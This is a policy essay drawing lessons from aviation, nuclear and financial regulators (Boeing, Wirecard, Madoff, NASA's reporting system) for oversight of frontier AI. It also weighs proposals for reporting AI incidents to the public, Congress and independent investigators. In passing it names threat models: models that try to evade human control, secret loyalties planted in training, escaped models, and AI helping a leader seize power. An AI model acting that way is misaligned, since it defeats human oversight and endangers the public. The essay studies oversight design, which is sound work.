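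The board's independence has produced honest findings, but the board cannot force anyone to act on them. In 1972 a badly designed cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The plane landed safely, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. Two years later another DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

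The board gave an equally clear warning in its 2014 report on a battery fire aboard a 787. It concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had ignored the worst effects of a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. Over the next three years, the FAA overlooked a similar gap in Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

Trump fired Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, in May 2025, but the board has continued to criticize the government. After an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board's investigators found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come fairly close there, including 85 when they had come extremely close. The FAA already had access to these records.

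In December 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the choice of delegates. The law closes the gap that Boeing relied on when it withheld the simulator result, but it is less clear how much has changed in practice. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one on how to assess new technology in old designs.

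### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

The FAA wanted to collect reports of such near misses but recognized that pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. It therefore asked NASA to run the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in 1976. NASA (2021) describes its role as an "independent honest-broker," separate from the employer and the regulator.

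Anyone involved in aviation can send a report to NASA, whose staff analyze it and remove identifying details before sharing it. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached.

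The volume of reports suggests that people trust these rules. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The annual number fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its *CALLBACK*.

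However, the number of reports measures willingness to report and doesn't show how many accidents the reports have prevented. NASA also lacks the staff to examine most reports closely. When Linda Connell ran the system, she told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Specialists screened every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, contacting the person who filed each one and publishing a summary.

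NASA cannot order anyone to act, either. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an airline captain used the system to complain that the plane's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient." The complaint led to no changes before the second crash, but journalists found it within days afterward because NASA publishes many reports without names.

### Lessons for AI regulators

AI developers have some of the freedom Boeing had to withhold alarming results, because laws such as SB 53 largely let them decide what to assess. Requiring companies to hand over the underlying test results would reduce that freedom, provided the government employed people who could interpret them.

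TEPCO's case suggests that officials would do better to secure the records before asking a company to check a whistleblower's claim, and to keep the whistleblower's name from other officials who deal with the company. If an engineer reported that a chief executive was misusing a private model, asking the company to check would warn the person most able to delete the logs.

Reporting to a body like NASA would also suit many AI incidents, and some proposals for reporting AI near misses copy NASA's system. It would help least with misuse by executives. NASA receives reports from a large workforce, and a dangerous airport or a confusing manual affects many crews, any of whom can report it. If a chief executive shares a model with only three trusted people, only those four could report its misuse, and all of them may be involved.

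Separating promotion from regulation keeps officials who want an industry to grow from overseeing it. Japan's trade ministry wanted more nuclear power and the FAA's managers wanted Boeing to succeed, but neither wanted to use a reactor or an airliner against domestic opponents. An official who receives a report about a powerful AI model may want the model for the government's own use, including against such opponents. An AI regulator would therefore need to be separate from the government's military and intelligence users as well as from the officials who promote the industry.

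The inquiries may be the hardest part of this oversight to reproduce for AI. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others because two planes had crashed and families were demanding an explanation. Without the crashes, the 2012 simulator result might still be in Boeing's files. If a model helped an executive or an official pressure legislators, no crash would prompt an inquiry, and a regulator that ignored a report about it could cite years without a visible accident as proof that it was doing its job. Investigators would need the power to examine access logs at unpredictable times, without waiting for evidence of harm.

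## Financial regulators that received warnings and did not act

Financial regulators can often inspect a firm's records before anyone knows of any harm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspected Bernard Madoff's investment business and still missed a multibillion-dollar fraud, because its staff did not know how to test what he told them. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, received years of warnings about the payments company Wirecard. BaFin had capable staff, but it trusted a prized national company and acted against the company's critics.

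### Wirecard and its critics

Wirecard started in 1999, processing payments for gambling and pornography sites, according to DW's *Wirecard* (2021). By September 2018 it had joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. The *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts since 2015, and on January 30, 2019, the newspaper reported that an executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts.

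The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes what BaFin did next. Two days after the article, BaFin began investigating whether someone was manipulating Wirecard's share price. On February 15 it asked a private panel that checked company accounts for the state to examine some of Wirecard's accounts. Three days later it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months, which stopped traders from betting that the price would fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists.

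BaFin therefore looked into the company as well as its critics, but the panel took almost 17 months to finish its examination. In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents listing 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through one of Wirecard's partners. Fifteen of them told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. The panel decided to wait for the results of an audit Wirecard had commissioned. In May 2020 BaFin still saw no substantial reason to doubt the panel's work. In June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

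### The finance ministry's influence

ESMA judged that BaFin had enough staff with strong skills. It was less satisfied with BaFin's independence from the finance ministry, which oversees it. BaFin had reported to the ministry on Wirecard so often, and in such detail, that ESMA saw a "heightened risk" of influence. Some reports described steps BaFin had not yet taken, which gave the ministry a chance to object. BaFin sent most of these reports on its own initiative and acknowledged that the amount of contact was unprecedented.

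ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions, but could not rule it out because it had no full record of the telephone calls between the two. It also learned that a few members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities. BaFin said a superior had reviewed every trade for misuse of inside information, but it kept no up-to-date record of what its employees owned.

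ESMA was not entirely independent of the events it reviewed, because it had endorsed the short-selling ban in 2019. Its review concentrated on the supervision of company accounts, so it did not reassess the ban.

*Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), a draft dissent by the opposition parties FDP, Linke and Grüne in the German parliament's Wirecard inquiry, called the ban on short selling Wirecard shares by BaFin, the German financial regulator, unlawful and traced it to an invented story. Wirecard had told Munich prosecutors that *Financial Times* staff wanted to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in negative coverage of Wirecard, and that Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from the company to refuse. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin without checking it. The main witnesses were a convicted money launderer and Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard executive who later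 fled.

The three parties blamed a collective failure of supervision and a longing for a "digital national champion." Former conservative politicians had lobbied for Wirecard, and Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted it on a 2019 trip to China. She testified that the company received no special treatment, according to AP's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021).

Matthias Hauer, a lawmaker from Merkel's own bloc, said the finance ministry should have intervened over the ban, which made Wirecard's claims of manipulation more credible. The ministry maintained in its *Sachstandsbericht und Chronologie Wirecard* that BaFin had pursued the allegations within its powers. The finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor that year, so his rivals had a political reason to blame him.

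National pride is also hard to prove as a motive. Short sellers sometimes spread false rumors, and the three parties conceded that BaFin had to choose between two hard-to-believe stories, an unprecedented fraud and a conspiracy involving respected journalists. But BaFin could have checked before choosing, and the ban and the complaint publicly committed it to Wirecard's version.

A government that relies on a frontier developer to stay ahead of China has a similar reason to believe the company over its critics. A law could insulate an AI regulator from industrial policy by forbidding its staff to tell ministers in advance about action against a particular company, except in an emergency. It could also require both sides to log every conversation about that company. Those logs would also protect honest officials. With such records, ESMA might have been able to clear the ministry.

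### The check that the SEC never completed

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to earn it by trading. An investigation by the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, found that the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business between June 1992 and December 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The SEC received one of these complaints in three versions. The 2005 version was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC also knew of two 2001 articles that questioned Madoff's unusually steady returns.

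The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations in response to the warnings. The most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent third party whether the trades took place. SEC staff came close to doing this several times.

| Inquiry | Attempt to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Sought records kept by the central securities depository | Staff got them from Madoff instead of the depository |
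| First of two examinations in 2004–05 | Drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data | Staff never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| Second of two examinations in 2004–05 | Asked the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity for the period, and nobody followed up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | Asked the industry regulator whether Madoff held options on a certain date | It reported none, and staff took no further steps |

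The last two replies contradicted what Madoff had told the SEC, so the agency had strong evidence of the fraud in its files but did not recognize it. Many of the staff were inexperienced, and Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that some junior employees did not understand options trading or Ponzi schemes. When examiners caught Madoff in a contradiction, they often just asked him about it, much as Japan's nuclear regulators had asked TEPCO, and accepted implausible answers. Two SEC offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them.

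Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that personal ties to the Madoff family had influenced the SEC's work, so more independence would not have helped. The examinations made the fraud worse, because Madoff reassured some hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had looked at his business. An AI developer could similarly tell its board or customers that it had reported a model and that the government had not objected. Officials who have not tested a report should say so publicly.

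Kotz was considering recommendations that would suit an AI regulator. Under them, examiners would verify a sample of trades with third parties whenever someone alleged fraud. Someone who knew the subject would review each complaint before the agency dismissed it, and the agency would record who made that decision and why.

For AI, officials could make a comparable check by using the model itself to repeat some of the safety tests that a developer reports. If the developer rents computing power, they could also compare its account of an internal model with the cloud provider's records. If the developer owns its data centers, no outside company keeps such records, so officials would need to inspect the machines. These checks require technical staff, and California's law does not require its Office of Emergency Services to have any.

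### Millions of suspicious activity reports

Six complaints in 16 years should have been manageable. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, receives far more warnings. Banks, casinos and other financial firms must send it a suspicious activity report when a transaction appears to involve crime. They filed 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier the total was 4.3 million.

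No official figure shows what share of suspicious activity reports anyone uses. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* explains that FinCEN receives only limited data on this from law enforcement. The closest official measure is for a different form, which banks file for cash transactions above $10,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023, and that most of the rest went unused. Suspicious activity reports probably get more attention, because someone at the bank has already judged the transaction suspicious, but sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most of them.

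The reports still help investigators. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report, which is about 10% of all the investigations opened. FinCEN also links 27.4% of the FBI's active public corruption investigations to suspicious activity or cash reports. Government users searched the database more than 63.9 million times that year, so a report that nobody reads on arrival may become useful when an investigator later looks up a name. Such a delay is workable for tracing money after a crime, but a warning about an escaped AI model loses most of its value if nobody reads it for a year.

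Banks have strong reasons to file too many reports. BuzzFeed News reports that a bank that flags a payment can still process it and profit from it, with little risk of prosecution. A bank that fails to file may face a large penalty. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms for violating the act. Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare and failing to file an important one costs $10 million. The bank would then save money, on average, by filing whenever the chance that the report will matter is above 1 in 20,000.

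Defensive filing can also hurt innocent customers. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that repeated reports may have led banks to drop lawful businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and hair stylists. In October 2025 FinCEN tried to reduce the paperwork by telling banks they do not have to document a decision not to file, according to PYMNTS. The 4.8 million figure does not reflect this change because the fiscal year had already ended.

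Suspicious payment reports did not stop Wirecard either. The German parties FDP, Linke and Grüne cite a German broadcaster's finding that the country's anti-money-laundering unit had 13 relevant reports before the insolvency. Eight days after BaFin banned short selling, Commerzbank also sent out a list of 345 suspicious payments, 343 of which went to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. The unit gave parliament only a blacked-out copy of the list.

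AI regulators do not yet receive more reports than they can review, because there are so few frontier developers, but they could if they required a separate report for every near miss. If five developers each ran a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 produced a near miss, officials would receive 500 reports a day, or more than 180,000 a year. A better rule would require immediate reports of a short list of serious events and quarterly totals for minor ones. Developers would keep the underlying logs so that officials could investigate unusual patterns, and would face no penalty for leaving a trivial event out of the immediate reports.

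### The outsiders who were right

Journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers identified the problems at Wirecard years before BaFin accepted them. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* and three other researchers, who had all started from public information, told the German parliament that they thought British or American regulators would have discussed their questions with them. The Madoff case suggests they were too optimistic about the Americans, since SEC staff had turned down a complainant's offers of more evidence.

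Wirecard collapsed after its auditor, Ernst & Young, learned that the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion of the company's money considered the documents confirming the deposits to be forged. Ernst & Young had approved Wirecard's accounts for years, so hiring an outside auditor did not guarantee a thorough check.

Several private firms with no legal power to demand records concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise, based on much the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. The fraud ended only when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

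A short seller makes money if a company's shares fall, and so has reason both to look hard for fraud and to exaggerate it. Regulators can test the claim, whatever they think of the person making it. The same applies to warnings from an AI company's competitors and former employees, who may have grudges as well as good information.

Wirecard's critics could study its published accounts, Madoff's critics could study the returns he claimed, and the researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could read the agents' public posts. Outsiders might have nothing comparable to examine if a chief executive had a private model. If developers had to publish how many internal models they run and how much computing power each one uses, outsiders would at least have some figures to question.

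## Proposals to send reports beyond the executive branch

Most of the reports that American developers make, or may soon have to make, go to officials who answer to a president or a governor. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, an early proposal from June 2024, deliberately sent reports to government agencies before the public, modeled on how security researchers warn a software company about a flaw before announcing it. It also suggested adding persuasion, manipulation and political strategy to the list of reportable capabilities, which would cover a model that helped an executive gain power. But the officials who first received such a report would work for a president who might want the same help.

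Four other designs would send information further, although the last is still only an idea.

| Design | What is reported | Who receives it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | New capabilities, training goals and safety arguments, or nearly all research | Everyone | Test the claims, publicize problems, press officials to act |
| Notice to the legislature | What the models can do and who uses them | Members of every major party and their technical staff | Hold hearings, demand documents, withhold money, pass laws |
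| Independent investigation | Serious incidents and near misses | Investigators from outside the company | Examine the evidence and recommend repairs |
| Duties triggered by government conduct | Official requests for exclusive access, weaker safeguards or secrecy | Legislators, an inspector general or a court | Question the officials or, if the law allows, block the request |

### Public disclosure

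Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about California's SB 1047 but agreed that the public knew too little about frontier AI. In October 2024 they published a proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They feared that only the companies, and perhaps the top of the American government, would know about highly capable systems. They called such an imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government."

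Under the proposal, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, even in an unfinished model, without revealing the methods behind it. It would also publish the goals and principles it trained its models to follow, along with its safety case, meaning its argument that a model would behave as intended or at least would not cause a catastrophe. The developer could redact secrets from the safety case, and no official would have to approve it. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks.

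A company's chief executive could get around the first measure fairly easily, because the company's own safety plan would define which capabilities count. If the plan covered weapons and hacking but not political persuasion, she could stay silent about a model that excelled at persuasion. Kokotajlo and Ball suggested the option of making announcements through the federal AI Safety Institute, which would let companies stay anonymous. That institute is now the Commerce Department's testing center, which answers to the president, so a president could interfere with the announcements. Companies could avoid this by publishing the announcements themselves, but they would lose their anonymity.

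Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "AI 2040" plan goes much further. Under what it calls total research transparency, the public would see almost all AI code, experiments and training runs immediately. Anyone could pay to run experiments in the same data centers as the companies' own researchers. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan would limit all information leaving a research data center to about one megabyte per second and copy it to a public database. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to send, even using the entire channel.

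This would make it much harder to plant a secret loyalty, because outsiders could examine every step of a model's training. It would also help the public tell a corrupt regulator from a fair one by letting people check whether a company the regulator punished had done anything wrong. The plan reveals less about how people use finished models, so an executive could still ask one for political advice in private, though she would have trouble keeping a better model than everyone else's.

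A staff member at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, welcomed the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence after working on METR's study of risks inside AI companies. For the study, METR had to justify each question in advance, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had provided. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors.

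The most serious objection is that published research would help spies and hostile states. The AI Futures Project estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under its plan. It expects 47% to leak if auditors worked inside the data centers and released redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. It replies that such strict secrecy is extremely hard to maintain and that poor regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. This argument is reasonable for publishing training methods, but weak for publishing something like a new attack on widely used cryptography. Kokotajlo and Ball's milder proposal would keep the attack itself secret.

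Companies would also lose trade secrets, though the milder proposal mostly avoids this. The METR writer concedes that total transparency would nearly wipe out some extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. The writer expects governments to settle for a weaker system that relies on outside auditors.

Disclosure could also intensify the race between developers, because a company that learned of a rival's breakthrough might hurry to match it. The AI Futures Project argues that total transparency would have the opposite effect, since no company could keep an advantage that everyone could copy. Its plan also assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit the pace of AI development and to monitor each other's data centers. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal includes neither total transparency nor such an agreement. Competitors would learn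 that a breakthrough was possible, but the first company could still profit from it, so partial disclosure might encourage racing more than either full disclosure or secrecy.

A determined president could classify the research or withdraw from the agreement with China. However, people would notice if a public stream of information stopped, whereas few would know if an official stopped reading confidential reports.

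### Notice to the legislature

When information is too sensitive to publish, Forethought recommends that companies share it with several groups, including many of their employees, executive officials, auditors, and legislators from all major parties. These groups would learn what internal models can do, who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Both the executive and the legislature would need technical experts. Forethought also wants trusted outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives to models with powerful strategic abilities, or at least to see how those people use them.

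Congress's experience with secret surveillance shows why a briefing alone is not enough. On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, first learned that the NSA was intercepting communications within the United States without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it (quoted in Shrader, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*). The secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. Even staff with the highest security clearances could not be present, according to the ACLU's *Good NSA Scandal Resource*.

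After the program became public in December 2005, Rockefeller said that the administration had never given the members it briefed a chance to approve or reject it, and had forbidden them to tell colleagues about it, even on their own committee. beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program* reproduces his statement.

The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, thought Rockefeller was making excuses. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005), he said that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts had a point. The Congressional Research Service later found that the ban on consulting colleagues was more a convention than a binding rule, according to FAS's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. The Constitution also protects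 members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing.

But exposing a lawful intelligence program could do great harm, and Rockefeller could not ask a lawyer whether this one was lawful. An engineer and a lawyer with the right clearances would have helped him decide whether to take that risk.

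They would not have given Rockefeller the votes to act. In February 2006, when the program was already public, he proposed that the committee investigate it, and Roberts blocked a vote until March, according to FAS. By May 2007 Rockefeller chaired the committee, but it was still waiting for the president's authorizations and the Justice Department's legal opinion more than a year after requesting them.

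Two House bills from 2026 would send reports of AI incidents to Congress, but neither fixes these problems. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous capabilities, models that try to evade human control, and similar events. The secretary would then inform ten congressional leaders, within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise.

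If one party controlled both chambers, eight of those ten leaders would belong to it, because the list includes six committee chairs but not the committees' senior members from the other party. A senator in Rockefeller's 2003 position would therefore not receive the report. The "Gang of Eight" arrangement for covert action, however, includes the senior member from the other party on each intelligence committee (Cumming, 2009, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). A president could also tell the Commerce Secretary to withhold a report, and the developer would have no duty to send Congress a copy.

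Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, Congress would learn even less. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, after releasing the broader draft that would have overridden some state laws. The bill's definition of an incident is better than California's because it covers loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. But Congress would receive only an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. A developer that deployed a model under a confidential national security arrangement could delay its public report on the model and send the report only to the Commerce Department.

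Under the bill, state attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. These powers are a real check on federal officials, but the bill lets those officials undermine it. If the US attorney general sued the same developer over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal case ended. A president who wanted to protect a developer could have the attorney general file a weak case and pursue it slowly.

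Congress would do better to have developers send their reports to it and to Commerce at the same time. Members of each party would need their own technical and legal staff with clearances, and the minority would need the power to force a closed hearing. *Turf Wars* (2020), a law review article, argues for letting the Gang of Eight sue when a president withholds information about an intelligence program. The power to sue would help against a stubborn president, but a lawsuit could take longer than the AI project it concerned.

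A developer's chief executive could defeat these proposals by leaving a private model out of her reports. She could also use the model to influence the people who read them, since the legislators who oversee AI would be obvious targets for a highly persuasive system.

### Independent investigation

People can learn of an incident without learning what caused it. GovAI points out that the investigations of the Hugging Face breach found useful lessons but left important questions unanswered, because they were voluntary and limited in scope. In September 2026, GovAI researcher Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations for changing the rules in American states and the EU.

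1. Companies should have to report near misses, which would include many failed break-ins.
2. The rules should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would remove the doubt about whether Europe's research exemption applies to an escaped test model.
3. Serious incidents and near misses should lead to an independent investigation, so that the company is not the only one to examine its own failure.
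4. It should be easier to identify whose AI agent did something. A business that finds an unknown agent in its systems needs to know which developer to contact.
5. The law should say which data developers must preserve, because an investigator can do little if the logs are gone.
6. Governments should test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
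7. Developers should have to plan repairs, regulators should check that they carry them out, and the whole industry should hear the lessons.

These changes would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California and given investigators much better evidence. They would do less about an executive who misuses a working model, although an investigator looking into something else might find her activity in the preserved logs.

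CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents and a way for the public to report them. Either plan depends heavily on who appoints and dismisses the investigators. A president could fire the leaders of an executive agency, as Trump did with the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, or leave positions empty.

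Congress could instead give the work to the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the office's head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. The office could not punish anyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. But the office could investigate and report to Congress, and a new law could give it access to developers' logs. The FRONTIER Act would have the office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

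Safe harbor rules need careful limits too. Moran's bill would prevent courts and agencies from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, although they could rely on facts they obtained elsewhere. This protection does not clearly extend to the developer's executives, so prosecutors might still be able to use a report against a chief executive personally. That would be a good result, because a company that reported its leader's misconduct would be protected but the leader would not.

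The bill offers much less protection against officials like those who excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work. It lets any agency use a report to prevent a risk to national security, and Hegseth cited such a risk to justify that exclusion. Congress could make candid reporting safer for suppliers by forbidding agencies to exclude them because of what they reported, unless the agencies had independent evidence of the danger.

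### Duties triggered by government conduct

Under the first three designs, somebody reports what a developer or its models have done. A law could also require a report when officials ask a developer for something dangerous, such as a model that nobody else may use, the removal of safeguards, or a promise not to tell Congress.

In 2026 Congress learned of two such requests mainly from the press. Representative George Whitesides's letter to Hegseth on the day of Anthropic's deadline could refer only to a "reported ultimatum" and object to it "if true" (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written to inform Congress, also relies on news reports for important parts of its account. In April, The Information revealed that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings for classified work at the government's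 request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Google's agreement may be harmless, since military users have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, but legislators could not judge that from a leak.

No one appears to have developed a proposal requiring AI developers to report beyond the executive branch. The closest is probably the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would limit how the Defense Department uses AI. According to congress.wiki (2026), the Defense Secretary could waive restrictions on autonomous lethal weapons for up to a year at a time and would have to notify Congress, with sensitive details in classified annexes. The official who wants the exception would therefore write the notice. Forethought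 suggests that AI systems could alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This might work even if everyone present was part of the plot, but a model could raise false alarms, and an executive could use a copy without the feature.

American companies must already tell the Commerce Department when they receive certain requests to join a foreign boycott, even if they refuse. Many federal contractors must also tell an agency's inspector general about credible evidence that their own people committed fraud or bribery in connection with a contract. Congress could combine these requirements by making a developer report certain government requests to an inspector general and to legislators from both parties, within perhaps three days and before complying.

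The list of requests that require notice would have to be short, because agencies routinely ask suppliers for customized products, and hundreds of notices about ordinary contract changes would make an important one easy to miss. A law might cover any request for exclusive use of a model above a set level of capability, to remove safeguards against domestic surveillance, or to keep something secret from the people who receive the notices. It would need an emergency exception that lets the developer comply first and report immediately afterward.

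Courts could do more than legislators to stop a request, but they normally decide disputes rather than monitor agencies, so a notice to a judge would accomplish little if neither the developer nor the government objected. For the most dangerous requests, Congress could require officials to get a judge's approval first, as they do for wiretaps. Judges on the special court for foreign intelligence surveillance already do this in secret. But officials can bypass such a court, as the Bush administration did when it started the program that troubled Rockefeller.

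A president could classify the request and order the company to stay silent. The law would therefore have to state that no secrecy order prevents notice to the cleared recipients, and protect companies and employees who give it. A president might still claim a constitutional power to control such information, and the company would have to decide whether to obey the president or the statute. A chief executive colluding with the president would send no notice. To make that harder, the law could require the company's lawyer and the engineer responsible for the safeguards to certify every quarter that they know of no unreported request. Either could lie, but would risk prosecution under a later administration.

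In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Congress should decide how the military may use AI instead of leaving it to improvised bargaining. Clear rules would also make notices more useful, because their readers would know which requests were illegal.

### A leader who removes the safeguards

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended protections on the way to seizing power. It still expects these protections to reduce the risk substantially, partly because a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may not try.

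It also argues that no leader acting alone can remove certain protections, such as government oversight or contract terms that a company enforces through its technology. The events of 2026 support this only in part. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite heavy pressure, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Such terms are much stronger if every leading developer insists on them. Oversight lasts longer when it has several sources, because a president can fire an inspector general in a day but would need much longer to win over both parties in Congress.

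Forethought adds that other protections will be harder to remove if they cost little and people understand why they exist. This favors short notices and fixed lists of serious events over detailed reports on everything a company does. A leader could justify ending an expensive system by calling it wasteful, but would have more trouble justifying an end to one-page notices.

Forethought points out that even the most powerful people have reason to support these protections if they do not know who will control the strongest AI. For example, a president may fear that an AI company's chief executive will be hostile, and the executive may have the same fear about the next president. This reasoning no longer holds once one of them has a decisive lead, so Congress would have a better chance of passing such a law before then.
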